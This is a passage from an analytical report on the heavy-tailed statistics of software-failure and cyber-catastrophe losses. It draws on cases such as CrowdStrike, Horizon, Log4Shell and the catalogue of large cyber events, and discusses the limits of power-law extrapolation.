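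Most incidents were routine, but the 100 largest took 25% of the hours. The tail followed a power law with an α of about 1.5, although in 3 of the 12 half-year periods a few extreme incidents lay above the fitted line. In one of those periods, 14 of the 3,355 incidents took 45% of the hours, and a single incident took 2,762 hours.

The fitted curve is a poor guide to the most extreme incidents. Incidents of more than 6 hours occurred every 3 days on average, so with an α of 1.5, incidents of more than 720 hours should occur about once in 11 years. Kuypers and Maillart report one every 466 days, about eight times as often, but this rate is imprecise because it is based on only about five incidents.

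α generally rose over the six years, so the tail grew lighter. Kuypers and Maillart credit better security practice. Their clearest example is disk encryption, which makes the data on a lost laptop unreadable without a password. Before the organisation encrypted its laptops, a few lost devices formed an extreme tail with an α of 0.52 and accounted for 45% of the time spent on lost devices. If a laptop held sensitive data, staff had to search its backups, work out what had been on it and notify the people affected. Encryption removed most of that work, partly because most American states do not require companies to notify anyone about encrypted data. The extreme cases disappeared after encryption, while α for the other lost devices barely changed, from 1.89 to 1.85.

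Encryption limits the harm a lost laptop can cause, although it does not prevent the loss. A tail index therefore partly measures an organisation's defences, and it can change when they do. An estimate from before the encryption policy would have overstated the risk afterwards. Conversely, an estimate based on past failures could understate the risk if a new kind of system gets around the measures that used to contain them.

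The evidence for a general improvement is weaker than the evidence that encryption helped. From about November 2012, the organisation required staff to log every event, however small. Logging more small incidents lowers the 99th percentile of effort even if large incidents remain just as common, and Kuypers and Maillart found that the time between large incidents stayed roughly stable. Large incidents clearly became a smaller share of the log, but they may not have become rarer. The encryption result avoids this problem because it concerns the extreme cases among lost devices, but this one organisation had only a handful of those and could have been lucky.

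### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike's software runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can detect attacks early. A failure in the kernel stops the whole machine, while a failure in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

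The update was a file of detection rules called Channel File 291. As The Hacker News (2024) explains, the crash happened because the rules could refer to 21 inputs but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mismatch had caused no trouble. A rule in the new file checked that input, and the software looked for it in memory beyond the end of the list. This out-of-bounds read, as CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* calls it, crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automated check had passed the file because the check was also designed for 21 inputs.

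The failure spread immediately because CrowdStrike released such files to all its customers at the same time. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but not new detection rules, which were meant to reach every machine before attackers did. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already downloaded it. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were Linux and macOS machines, which do not use the file.

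The damage was reversible because the faulty file did not erase data or copy itself to other machines, and deleting it stopped the crashes. However, many computers crashed again before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were back within hours. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, and that the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that CrowdStrike introduced the missing check on the length of the list and hired two outside firms to review its code.

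Estimates of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage differ mainly because they cover different victims. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, put the direct losses of the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that. CyberCube, another risk modeller, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike for negligence. A court in Georgia allowed the case to proceed in May 2025. All of these figures except Delta's are model estimates, not sums of audited losses.

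Even the $10 billion estimate comes to only about $1,200 per computer. The update reached many machines because of how CrowdStrike distributed files, but it did little lasting harm to each because of the kind of bug it happened to contain. A bug that corrupted disks, or an attacker who controlled CrowdStrike's update system, could have reached the same machines in the same 78 minutes. The total loss is therefore a poor measure of how bad such an event could be.

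### Deaths and other harm to people

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), the best-known count of deaths involving computers, found about 1,100 worldwide up to the end of 1992, with a very wide margin of error. MacKenzie attributed more than 90% of them to the interaction between people and computers, such as a crew misreading a display, and about 4% to physical faults. Software errors accounted for no more than 3%, or about 30 deaths.

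Of those 30 people, 28 died in February 1991, when an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks. The US General Accounting Office found that the battery's clock had drifted during about 100 hours of continuous operation, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. Restarting the system would have reset the clock. The Army had warned users about very long running times without saying how long was too long, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack. Two events are too few to estimate a tail index, but having nearly all the deaths in one of them is what a heavy tail would produce. MacKenzie relied largely on cases that computer specialists had reported to one another, which probably overrepresent dramatic accidents compared with ordinary ones in factories.

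The other two deaths MacKenzie counted involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, though most later accounts attribute three deaths to it. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents from regulators' files and other documents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Earlier models had hardware locks that blocked an unsafe beam, but the Therac-25 relied on software. If an operator corrected the settings within about eight seconds, the machine could fire a powerful beam without the parts that normally spread it out. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. The manufacturer at first insisted that the machine could not have caused them, and a physicist at a Texas hospital had to work out how to reproduce the fault. Few people were harmed because only 11 machines existed and each treated one patient at a time.

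Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and activated repeatedly if that sensor was faulty. It brought down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020). The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded all 387 planes within days.

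The Post Office Horizon scandal in Britain lasted much longer. Horizon was accounting software that showed shortfalls in branch accounts where no money was missing. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon data. The public inquiry led by Wyn Williams heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result (inquiry report, volume 1, 2025). Horizon could cause these convictions only if investigators, lawyers and courts trusted its figures, so the Post Office could have stopped the harm at any time without switching the software off.

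| Case | Exposure | From first harm to halt | What stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 11 machines, one patient at a time | About 20 months | Regulators called for an end to routine use |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 387 planes, each carrying up to about 200 people | Four and a half months | Regulators grounded the fleet |
| Horizon | Thousands of branches | About 15 years | The Post Office stopped prosecuting |
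| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the file | Technicians deleted the file |

The speed of detection depended mostly on how visible the failure was. Millions of computers showed a blue screen at the same time, so CrowdStrike could easily see that the crashes were connected. The two plane crashes were equally visible, but investigators could not convince regulators that the first was not a one-off until the second happened. The Therac-25 and Horizon failures affected one person at a time and had other plausible explanations. Hospitals suspected electrical faults, and the Post Office suspected theft. The Therac-25's manufacturer and the Post Office also had reasons to defend their systems.

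Being able to switch a system off helped only once someone was willing to do so. Hospitals could treat patients with other machines and airlines could fly other planes, so stopping was expensive but feasible. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, which would have saved the 157 people who died in the second.

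## Worms, shared flaws and other system-wide events

When a failure affects one organisation, the size of that organisation limits the loss. A system-wide event can cause larger losses because it harms many organisations at once. The classic cause is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. WannaCry in May 2017 and NotPetya in June 2017 spread through the same flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry locked its victims' files and demanded payment, while NotPetya destroyed data. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, where it first spread through tax software, but it reached at least 65 countries.

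### Johansmeyer's catalogue

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, compiled the first catalogue of what such events cost. It lists 21 attacks since 1998 that each harmed a significant number of victims and cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars. Together they cost $310.4 billion, an average of $14.8 billion each. The catalogue excludes the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion, because it struck only one company.

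Two email worms, MyDoom (2004) at $66.6 billion and SoBig (2003) at $65.2 billion, account for 42% of the losses. Only eight events exceeded the average. NotPetya fell below it, despite its reputation as the costliest cyberattack in history. The US government estimated its cost at $10 billion, or $11.9 billion in 2023 dollars. WannaCry cost $4.8 billion. About 93% of the losses occurred from 1998 to 2008, and the last above-average event was StormWorm in 2007, at about $16 billion.

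Johansmeyer has since updated the catalogue twice. *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* added four events from 2023 and 2024: attacks on the file-transfer program MOVEit, the medical payments company Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software company CDK, and the CrowdStrike outage. System-wide events had become more frequent but smaller. The four added only $5.7 billion, which brought the total to $326.4 billion and lowered the average per event to $13.1 billion.

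The latest version, in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), lists 24 events with losses totalling about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. SoBig and MyDoom account for 41% of that. The article's summary by category adds up to about $378 billion, so even the total is uncertain by several per cent.

The Hill estimator gives an α of about 1.0 (standard error 0.3) for the ten events above $10 billion in this version. That is compatible with the estimates for individual cyber losses. For all 24 events above $800 million, it gives about 0.5, which would mean a much heavier tail. However, Johansmeyer notes that smaller events attract little publicity, so missing events near the threshold may have lowered this estimate.

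### Where the loss estimates come from

Johansmeyer warns that many of his figures come from media sites and company blogs, which rarely explain their methods and often repeat one another. The 2026 version draws on 93 estimates from 20 sources. Ten of the events have only one estimate or several identical ones. The only source for the earliest event, a 1998 virus called Chernobyl, gave a range from $250 million to "several billions". Johansmeyer chose $1 billion and calls the choice "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

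The table shows how much the published estimates differ for some of the best-known events. All figures are in billions of dollars, and only the last column adjusts for inflation.

| Event | Year | Published estimates | Johansmeyer's choice | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 7.7–15 | 15 | 32.3 |
| Klez | 2001 | 9–19.8 | 18.9 | 39.6 |
| SoBig | 2003 | 30–37.1 | 37 | 73.0 |
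| MyDoom | 2004 | 4–38.5 | 38 | 72.8 |
| WannaCry | 2017 | 4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | 3–57 | 10 | 13.0 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 1–15.8 | 1 | 1.0 |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | 1–5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The figures for Klez, SoBig and MyDoom depend heavily on mi2g, a security firm whose critics accused it of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Where other estimates disagreed, Johansmeyer used the ones that mi2g's figure supported, which were the higher ones each time. He argues that any exaggeration would strengthen his case, because the true losses would be smaller than the ones he lists.

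That is a fair defence of the claim that past losses were manageable, but it doesn't support the claim that losses have fallen since 2008. If the early estimates are too high, part of the fall is an artefact. Johansmeyer also used high estimates for the early worms and low ones for MOVEit and CrowdStrike, which makes the fall look larger. At $15.8 billion, MOVEit would be an above-average event. If NotPetya cost $57 billion, the top of a range from the research organisation RAND, it would be the largest event in the catalogue, at about $74 billion in 2025 dollars.

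Johansmeyer has good reasons to reject the high figures for MOVEit. They come from multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard cost per record, although cyber losses have no clear relationship to record counts. By that method, the reinsurer Wilton Re would have lost about $200 million, nearly 80% of its life and health premiums for 2023, yet it announced no such loss. Insurance executives also told Johansmeyer that $1 billion was a more realistic figure for MOVEit. The fall in losses is therefore probably real, but the estimate of its size depends on one person's judgement of weak sources.

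### Larger scenarios and a short record

Johansmeyer concludes that people overestimate the danger of a cyber catastrophe. WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks by states within weeks of each other, together cost about a fifth as much as Hurricane Ida did in 2021. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024, almost as much as all the cyber events in his catalogue since 1998 combined. Economies regularly absorb losses on that scale, so he recommends spending more on recovery and insurance and less on preparing for a single enormous attack.

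Insurers have considered much larger losses. A 2015 study commissioned by Lloyd's of London estimated that a cyberattack that blacked out the north-eastern United States would cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. A second study in 2023 estimated that a broad attack on the global financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, about ten times the total of Johansmeyer's catalogue. FDD's *The Economic Costs of Cyber Risk* (2021), a memo from an American think tank, models failures at a regional utility and at a company that runs other firms' computer systems. It finds that poor security at a single company could cost more than a major natural disaster.

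These figures come from models of events that have never happened. Johansmeyer gives them little weight because they extrapolate far beyond the data. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that loss estimates for such scenarios can vary tenfold depending on their assumptions.

Near misses are better evidence that much larger losses are possible. In InsuranceERM's *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, the risk modeller CyberCube agrees that the world economy has coped well so far, but considers far larger losses "quite plausible" given how some past events could have gone. WannaCry is an example. On the day the attack began, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. The worm was designed to stop if that address responded, so the registration halted most of the spread. Hutchins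 had not known it would do so.

Johansmeyer's catalogue also covers too short a period to say much about rare events. If events of a given size occur independently and on average once every T years, the chance of seeing none in t years is

P(none in t years) = e^(−t/T)

If a $1 trillion event happened once a century on average, the chance of seeing none in 27 years would be 76%. If it happened once in a thousand years, the chance would be 97%. The absence of such an event since 1998 therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only rates above about once in nine years. The calculation assumes a constant rate, although defences and society's dependence on software have both changed greatly since SoBig.

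The catalogue is therefore good evidence that losses of tens of billions of dollars are rare and survivable, but forecasters cannot use it to determine whether a loss a hundred times larger is a once-a-century event or practically impossible.

### Scores and exploited flaws

Records of security flaws are far more plentiful than records of catastrophes, but they show potential harm rather than actual losses. Each publicly known flaw receives an identifier called a CVE number, and most receive a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage that would do to the affected system, but not how many systems contain the flaw or what they are worth.

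CVSS scores cannot exceed 10, so a histogram of them cannot show a heavy tail and contains no information about α. A flaw in a program with a hundred users can receive the same score as a flaw in software on a hundred million computers, although the second could cause a million times as much harm.

Attackers also ignore most flaws, including most of those with high scores. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, compared 400,837 public flaws with a list of 1,733 that attackers had used. Of the 54,012 flaws with a score of at least 9, attackers had used 626, or 1.2%. The share for all flaws was about 0.4%, so high-scoring flaws were more likely to be exploited. But about one in nine exploited flaws scored below 7, a common cut-off for urgent repairs. Heaton had only current scores, and analysts tend to raise scores after first assigning them, so the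 original scores may have been a worse guide.

The share is higher for recent flaws. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counts 495 flaws with their first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

The lower share does not mean that attackers exploited fewer flaws. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the number of published flaws can grow for reasons unrelated to security. The number of exploited flaws also depends on who counts them. For 2025, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884, against 245 in the catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, recorded 57,883 published flaws and 674 new listings of exploited ones in the first eight months of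 2026, but it does not calculate a share from them.

### Log4Shell

The number of flaws matters less than where they are. One flaw in a component on 10 million computers has the same reach as 10,000 flaws that each affect 1,000 computers. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. It advises companies to rank flaws by how likely an attack is, how exposed the affected systems are and how far the damage could spread.

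Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, shows how much a shared component can matter. The flaw was in Log4j, a free, volunteer-maintained program that other software uses to log events such as failed logins. If the text Log4j received contained an instruction in a particular format, Log4j would contact the internet address in that instruction and could then download and run code from there. An attacker could therefore take over a server by typing a line of text into any box whose contents the server logged, such as the chat box in the game Minecraft.

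The feature had been in Log4j since 2013. Developers had built Log4j into components that other developers then built into their products, so many companies did not know they were running it. Fixing the flaw in Log4j itself took days, but finding and updating every copy was much harder. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more.

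Log4Shell received the maximum severity score of 10, but so did many less important flaws. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, scored only 5 at the time, although it let outsiders read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers.

The Board also found that attackers had used Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no major attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw. Log4Shell does not appear in Johansmeyer's catalogue. A flaw can affect a huge number of systems and still cause limited losses if engineers repair the most important ones before anyone uses it destructively.

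### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. The breach began in June, but the theft took only minutes (The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), the hackers gained access through a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools.

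Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that about $3 billion of the stolen money was soon frozen. Binance closed for several days and replaced the missing coins from its reserves. The theft would not qualify for Johansmeyer's catalogue because it had one main victim, although only ten of the catalogue's 24 events cost more.

The theft was about 4.5 times as large as TraderTraitor's $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. If α is 0.9, as Eling and colleagues estimated for malicious losses in Advisen, about 26% of thefts larger than Bybit's would be at least 4.5 times as large as Bybit's, so the jump is not strong evidence that the severity distribution has changed. The size of the theft also reflects how much money one exchange held, which fits Maillart and Sornette's explanation that heavy tails come from the sizes of the victims.

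Greig also cites figures from the analysis company Chainalysis, which put the average loss per North Korean attack at $50 million in 2021 and $185 million in 2026. Severity may be growing, but averages are unreliable when α is near 1. A single theft of $6.3 billion would raise the average of 50 attacks by $126 million, almost the whole increase. A rise in the median would be better evidence that thefts in general had become larger.

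### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The evidence on AI-assisted attacks is mainly about frequency. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 2026 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers used software that lets AI models search for weaknesses and break into systems with little human help. The software was made for security testers, but criminals were combining it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

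*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that AI attack tools work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and cost little to run. However, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave typical attackers no new capability. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC gave no figures for losses, so its report is not evidence that the average attack has become more harmful.

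AI has also increased the number of flaws that defenders know about. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase as fast as the discovery of flaws.

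More frequent attacks would produce larger record losses even if the severity distribution stayed the same. When losses follow a power law with tail exponent α, the typical largest of n losses grows as n^(1/α). If α is 0.9, doubling the number of attacks would make the typical largest loss about 2.2 times as large.

AI could also change the severity distribution by giving defenders less time to respond. WannaCry appeared about two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, so prompt updates would have protected its victims. If AI tools could find a flaw in a shared component and attack thousands of organisations before a patch existed, incidents that are now separate could become one system-wide event. The NCSC considers current AI tools easy to detect because they generate so much suspicious activity, but it warns that future versions may be stealthier.

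## How far a fitted tail can be extrapolated

Almost every study of software losses finds a heavy tail, but that does not settle the probability of an event far larger than any on record. Two curves can fit the recorded losses equally well, which leaves little basis for choosing between them. Their probabilities for larger events can still differ a hundredfold. Clauset and colleagues warn that forecasts of rare events, such as major earthquakes and meteor impacts, can differ enormously for this reason.

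### How to test for a power law

Clauset and colleagues recommend first estimating the threshold above which a power law may hold. The analyst tries many thresholds, fits a power law to the observations above each one, and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. The analyst then chooses the threshold for which this gap is smallest. In simulations, the method worked well with about 1,000 observations above the threshold, but the tails of dollar losses in the Advisen and SAS databases contain between 34 and 87 observations.

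The analyst then estimates α by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. For a power law, this gives the Hill estimator. Many earlier researchers instead fitted a straight line to a histogram with logarithmic axes. On 10,000 artificial observations with a true tail index of 1.5, maximum likelihood gave 1.50, while the line through the histogram gave 0.39, with a stated error of only 0.05.

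The formula for α returns a value for any data, so an estimate of α does not show that the data follow a power law. To check the fit, the analyst generates a few thousand artificial datasets from the fitted power law and repeats the whole fitting process on each. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that lie further from their own best fit than the real data lie from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less.

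Small datasets pass this test too easily. Artificial datasets of 100 observations or fewer usually passed even when they were drawn from a lognormal or even an exponential distribution. The procedure therefore ends by comparing the power law directly with the alternatives. A likelihood ratio shows which curve makes the data more probable, and a second test shows whether the difference could be due to chance. Often the difference could be due to chance, in which case the data do not support choosing one curve over the other.

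Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that other researchers had described as power laws. They firmly rejected the power law for seven. Only one dataset, the word frequencies in *Moby-Dick*, fitted a power law well and had no plausible alternative. For ten others, including deaths in wars and in terrorist attacks, both a power law and a lognormal were plausible. The dataset closest to software failures covered 211 American power blackouts, measured by the number of customers affected. Its tail index was about 1.3, but the tail contained only 59 blackouts, too few to rule out even an exponential.

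### The exponential cut-off

For another ten datasets, Clauset and colleagues preferred a power law with an exponential cut-off. Its probability density is

p(x) ∝ x^(−α−1) × e^(−x/L)

The first factor is an ordinary power law with tail index α. The second makes large events rarer, and L is the size at which it starts to matter. The second factor is 0.90 at a tenth of L, 0.37 at L, and about 0.00005 at ten times L. If the largest event on record is only a tenth of L, the data will look like a plain power law even though events a hundred times larger are practically impossible.

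A goodness-of-fit test can also miss a cut-off. For the intensity of solar flares, the plain power law had a p-value of 1.00, the best possible result, but the direct comparison still clearly favoured a power law with a cut-off.

In 2012, a dispute arose over what these results imply about disasters. In *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson saw "resounding support for power laws" in them. He picked out the quantities with a tail index below 1, for which the few largest events make up most of the total. They included wars (0.7), solar flares (0.79) and earthquakes (0.64), though he noted that a power law with a cut-off fitted earthquakes better. He concluded that these were among the disasters to worry about most.

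Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the original paper, replied in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012). Shalizi argued that predictions of a disaster that kills most of humanity depend on the tail being a pure power law, and that the data give little support for one. For forest fires, solar flares and earthquakes, a power law with a cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure one, and the cut-off removes the giant events. For wars, the difference was small. Someone with other reasons to believe that wars follow a power law could keep that belief, but the data would not support it over a lognormal.

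Hanson accepted that a cut-off gives less reason to fear the worst disasters, but still thought that people should consider the possibility of one. A good fit in the middle of a distribution is not evidence for giant events, but it does not rule them out. Data on software failures also leave that possibility open, because Henderson and colleagues could not tell from the insurance claims they analysed whether the distribution had a cut-off or was a plain power law.

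### Solar storms

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, measured how much the choice of curve can matter. The Carrington event, a solar storm in 1859, produced auroras as far south as Havana. A similar storm today might cause long blackouts across whole continents. The astronomer Peter Riley had estimated a 12% chance of another storm of that size within a decade, a figure the news media repeated widely.

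Roodman (2015), in *Geomagnetic Storms*, reanalysed 373 storms from 1957 to 2014, measuring each by how much it weakened the Earth's magnetic field near the equator. The strongest, in 1989, reached 589 nanotesla, and researchers put the Carrington event at about 850. A Riley-style power law gave a 17.6% chance per decade of a storm that strong. A generalised Pareto distribution, whose tail can fall faster than a power law's if the data do, gave 0.33% and fitted the largest storms better.

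The two estimates differ by a factor of about 50, although the Carrington event was only 1.4 times as strong as the 1989 storm. A $1 trillion cyber event would be about 15 times as large as the costliest in Johansmeyer's original catalogue.

Roodman later found that the confidence interval around the lower estimate was too narrow. Extreme value methods often rely on formulas that are accurate only for large samples, but extreme storms are rare, so their records are small. In simulations, most of the methods Roodman tried produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 85% to 90% of the time. *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* (2017) used better methods, which raised the estimate from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade. The upper end of the confidence interval rose from 4.0% to 11.6%, almost as high as Riley's 12%, while the lower end stayed at 0%.

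The longer historical record does little to distinguish the power law from the revised estimate. Roodman considers the 20 decades since the Industrial Revolution, which included one storm of Carrington strength. The power law predicts about four such storms in that time, and the revised estimate predicts 0.14. The probability of exactly one is about 8% under the power law and 12% under the revised estimate. The case for the revised estimate therefore rests mainly on the shape of the modern data.

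### A trillion-dollar cyber event

The same problem affects estimates of a software failure that costs $1 trillion. The original version of the catalogue, in Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats: the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, lists 21 events of at least $0.8 billion in 25 years, or 0.84 a year. If their losses follow a power law from that threshold upwards, the annual rate of events above x billion dollars is

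0.84 × (0.8/x)^α

For illustration, this section uses three of Eling and colleagues' estimates of α (0.64, 0.90 and 1.15). These estimates describe losses at single organisations, and nobody has shown that they apply to events that harm many at once. A loss above $1 trillion occurs about once in 110 years with α = 0.64, once in 730 years with α = 0.90, and once in 4,300 years with α = 1.15.

No event in the catalogue exceeded $100 billion. Over 25 years, the three values predict 0.96, 0.27 and 0.08 events above that size, so the chance of seeing none is 38%, 76% and 92% respectively. Seeing none is only 2.4 times as likely under the lightest tail as under the heaviest, although their rates of trillion-dollar events differ by a factor of 38.

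The table adds three other tails, all with the same rate of 0.84 events a year above $0.8 billion. The first is the power law with α = 0.64 and a simple cut-off, which multiplies the probability of a loss above x by e^(−x/L), with L set at $200 billion. The other two are a power law and a lognormal fitted directly to the 24 losses in Johansmeyer's 2026 catalogue. The lognormal fit accounts for the catalogue's omission of smaller events.

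| Assumed tail | Expected events above $100 billion in 25 years | Chance of none | Average time between events above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.64 | 0.96 | 38% | 110 years |
| Power law, α = 0.90 | 0.27 | 76% | 730 years |
| Power law, α = 1.15 | 0.08 | 92% | 4,300 years |
| α = 0.64 with cut-off at $200 billion | 0.58 | 56% | 17,000 years |
| Power law fitted to the catalogue, α = 0.50 | 1.9 | 15% | 42 years |
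| Lognormal fitted to the catalogue, σ = 2.0 | 0.83 | 44% | 800 years |

An assumed cut-off at $200 billion makes a trillion-dollar event about 150 times rarer than under the plain power law, but the absence of losses above $100 billion favours the cut-off by a factor of only 1.5. A cut-off at $1 trillion would lengthen the average interval between such events only from 110 to about 310 years.

The two direct fits use the same 24 losses, but their results differ by a factor of 19. The estimate also depends on the threshold. Fitting only the ten events above $10 billion gives an α of about 1.0, which implies a trillion-dollar loss once in 270 years. Clauset and colleagues advise caution with fewer than 50 observations, and even 100 may be too few to distinguish a power law from other distributions.

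The borrowed values of α also fit the middle of the catalogue poorly. Eight of the original 21 events exceeded the average of $14.8 billion, while the three values predict 3.2, 1.5 and 0.7 such events. Either the tail of system-wide losses is heavier in this range than the tail of losses at single organisations, or the catalogue lacks many events just above $0.8 billion. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because smaller events attract little publicity.

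A trillion-dollar loss would be about 15 times the catalogue's record of $66.6 billion, but new records in heavy-tailed data often exceed the old ones by wide margins. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest terrorist attack. Clauset and Woodard, in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), put the chance of at least one attack that deadly since 1968 at 11% to 35%. Under the three borrowed values, 18%, 9% or 4% of all losses above the catalogue's record would exceed $1 trillion.

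*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) gives a rough guide to how far into the tail data can support an estimate. Its result concerns expected shortfall, the average loss in a given worst fraction of cases. With N observations from a power law with a finite mean, analysts cannot in general estimate expected shortfall reliably when that fraction is smaller than some constant divided by N. The paper calls even this limit optimistic, because it assumes that the power law is correct. For the original catalogue, 1/N is about 5%. With α = 0.90, only about 0.16% of events above $0.8 billion would exceed $1 trillion, a fraction about 30 times smaller than 1/N.

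### Ceilings

A plain power law has no upper limit, although a loss can't exceed what there is to lose and an event can't kill more people than are alive. When α is 1 or less, it also has an infinite mean. This causes practical trouble for regulators because, as Chen and Wang point out, the expected shortfall they use to decide how much capital a company must hold can then be infinite.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, explain how a finite world can produce data that appear to have an infinite mean. If the ceiling is far above the largest observation, the data look the same with or without it. Taleb and Cirillo therefore replace each loss y with a new quantity z that has no ceiling:

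z = u − H × ln((H − y)/(H − u))

Here u is the smallest loss and H is the ceiling. For a loss y far below H, z is almost equal to y, but as y approaches H, z grows without limit. An analyst can fit a power law to z and then convert the results back to losses, which gives a finite average. Taleb and Cirillo call this average the "shadow mean" because it is not visible in the data.

Most of the average loss can come from events larger than any on record. For a rough calculation, suppose that losses start at $0.8 billion, that α is 0.64, and that any loss above $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, counts as $100 trillion. The average loss is then about $150 billion, ten times the average in the original catalogue. About 94% of it comes from the part of each loss that exceeds the $66.6 billion record.

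The ceiling has almost no effect on the chance of a trillion-dollar loss. With H at $100 trillion, a loss of $1 trillion corresponds to a z of about $1.005 trillion, which lowers the probability of such a loss by less than 1%. The ceiling matters only for losses close to it, such as a loss of $90 trillion, which corresponds to a z of about $230 trillion. Physical limits are therefore a good reason to reject an infinite mean, but not to expect a cut-off at a few hundred billion dollars. Such a cut-off would need a separate cause, such as the number of computers that share a flaw or the speed with which engineers can repair them. Clauset and colleagues advise researchers to look for mechanisms of this kind when statistical tests cannot distinguish between two curves.

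The ceiling on losses also depends on what the data measure. Taleb and Cirillo note that a company's market value limits its losses. They also note that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, usually caps the payout on each contract but can still lose far more if many contracts cover the same source of risk. In a system-wide software failure, each victim's loss is likewise limited, but the total grows with the number of victims. The tail for single organisations may therefore bend downwards at much smaller losses than the tail for system-wide events does.

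### Changing conditions

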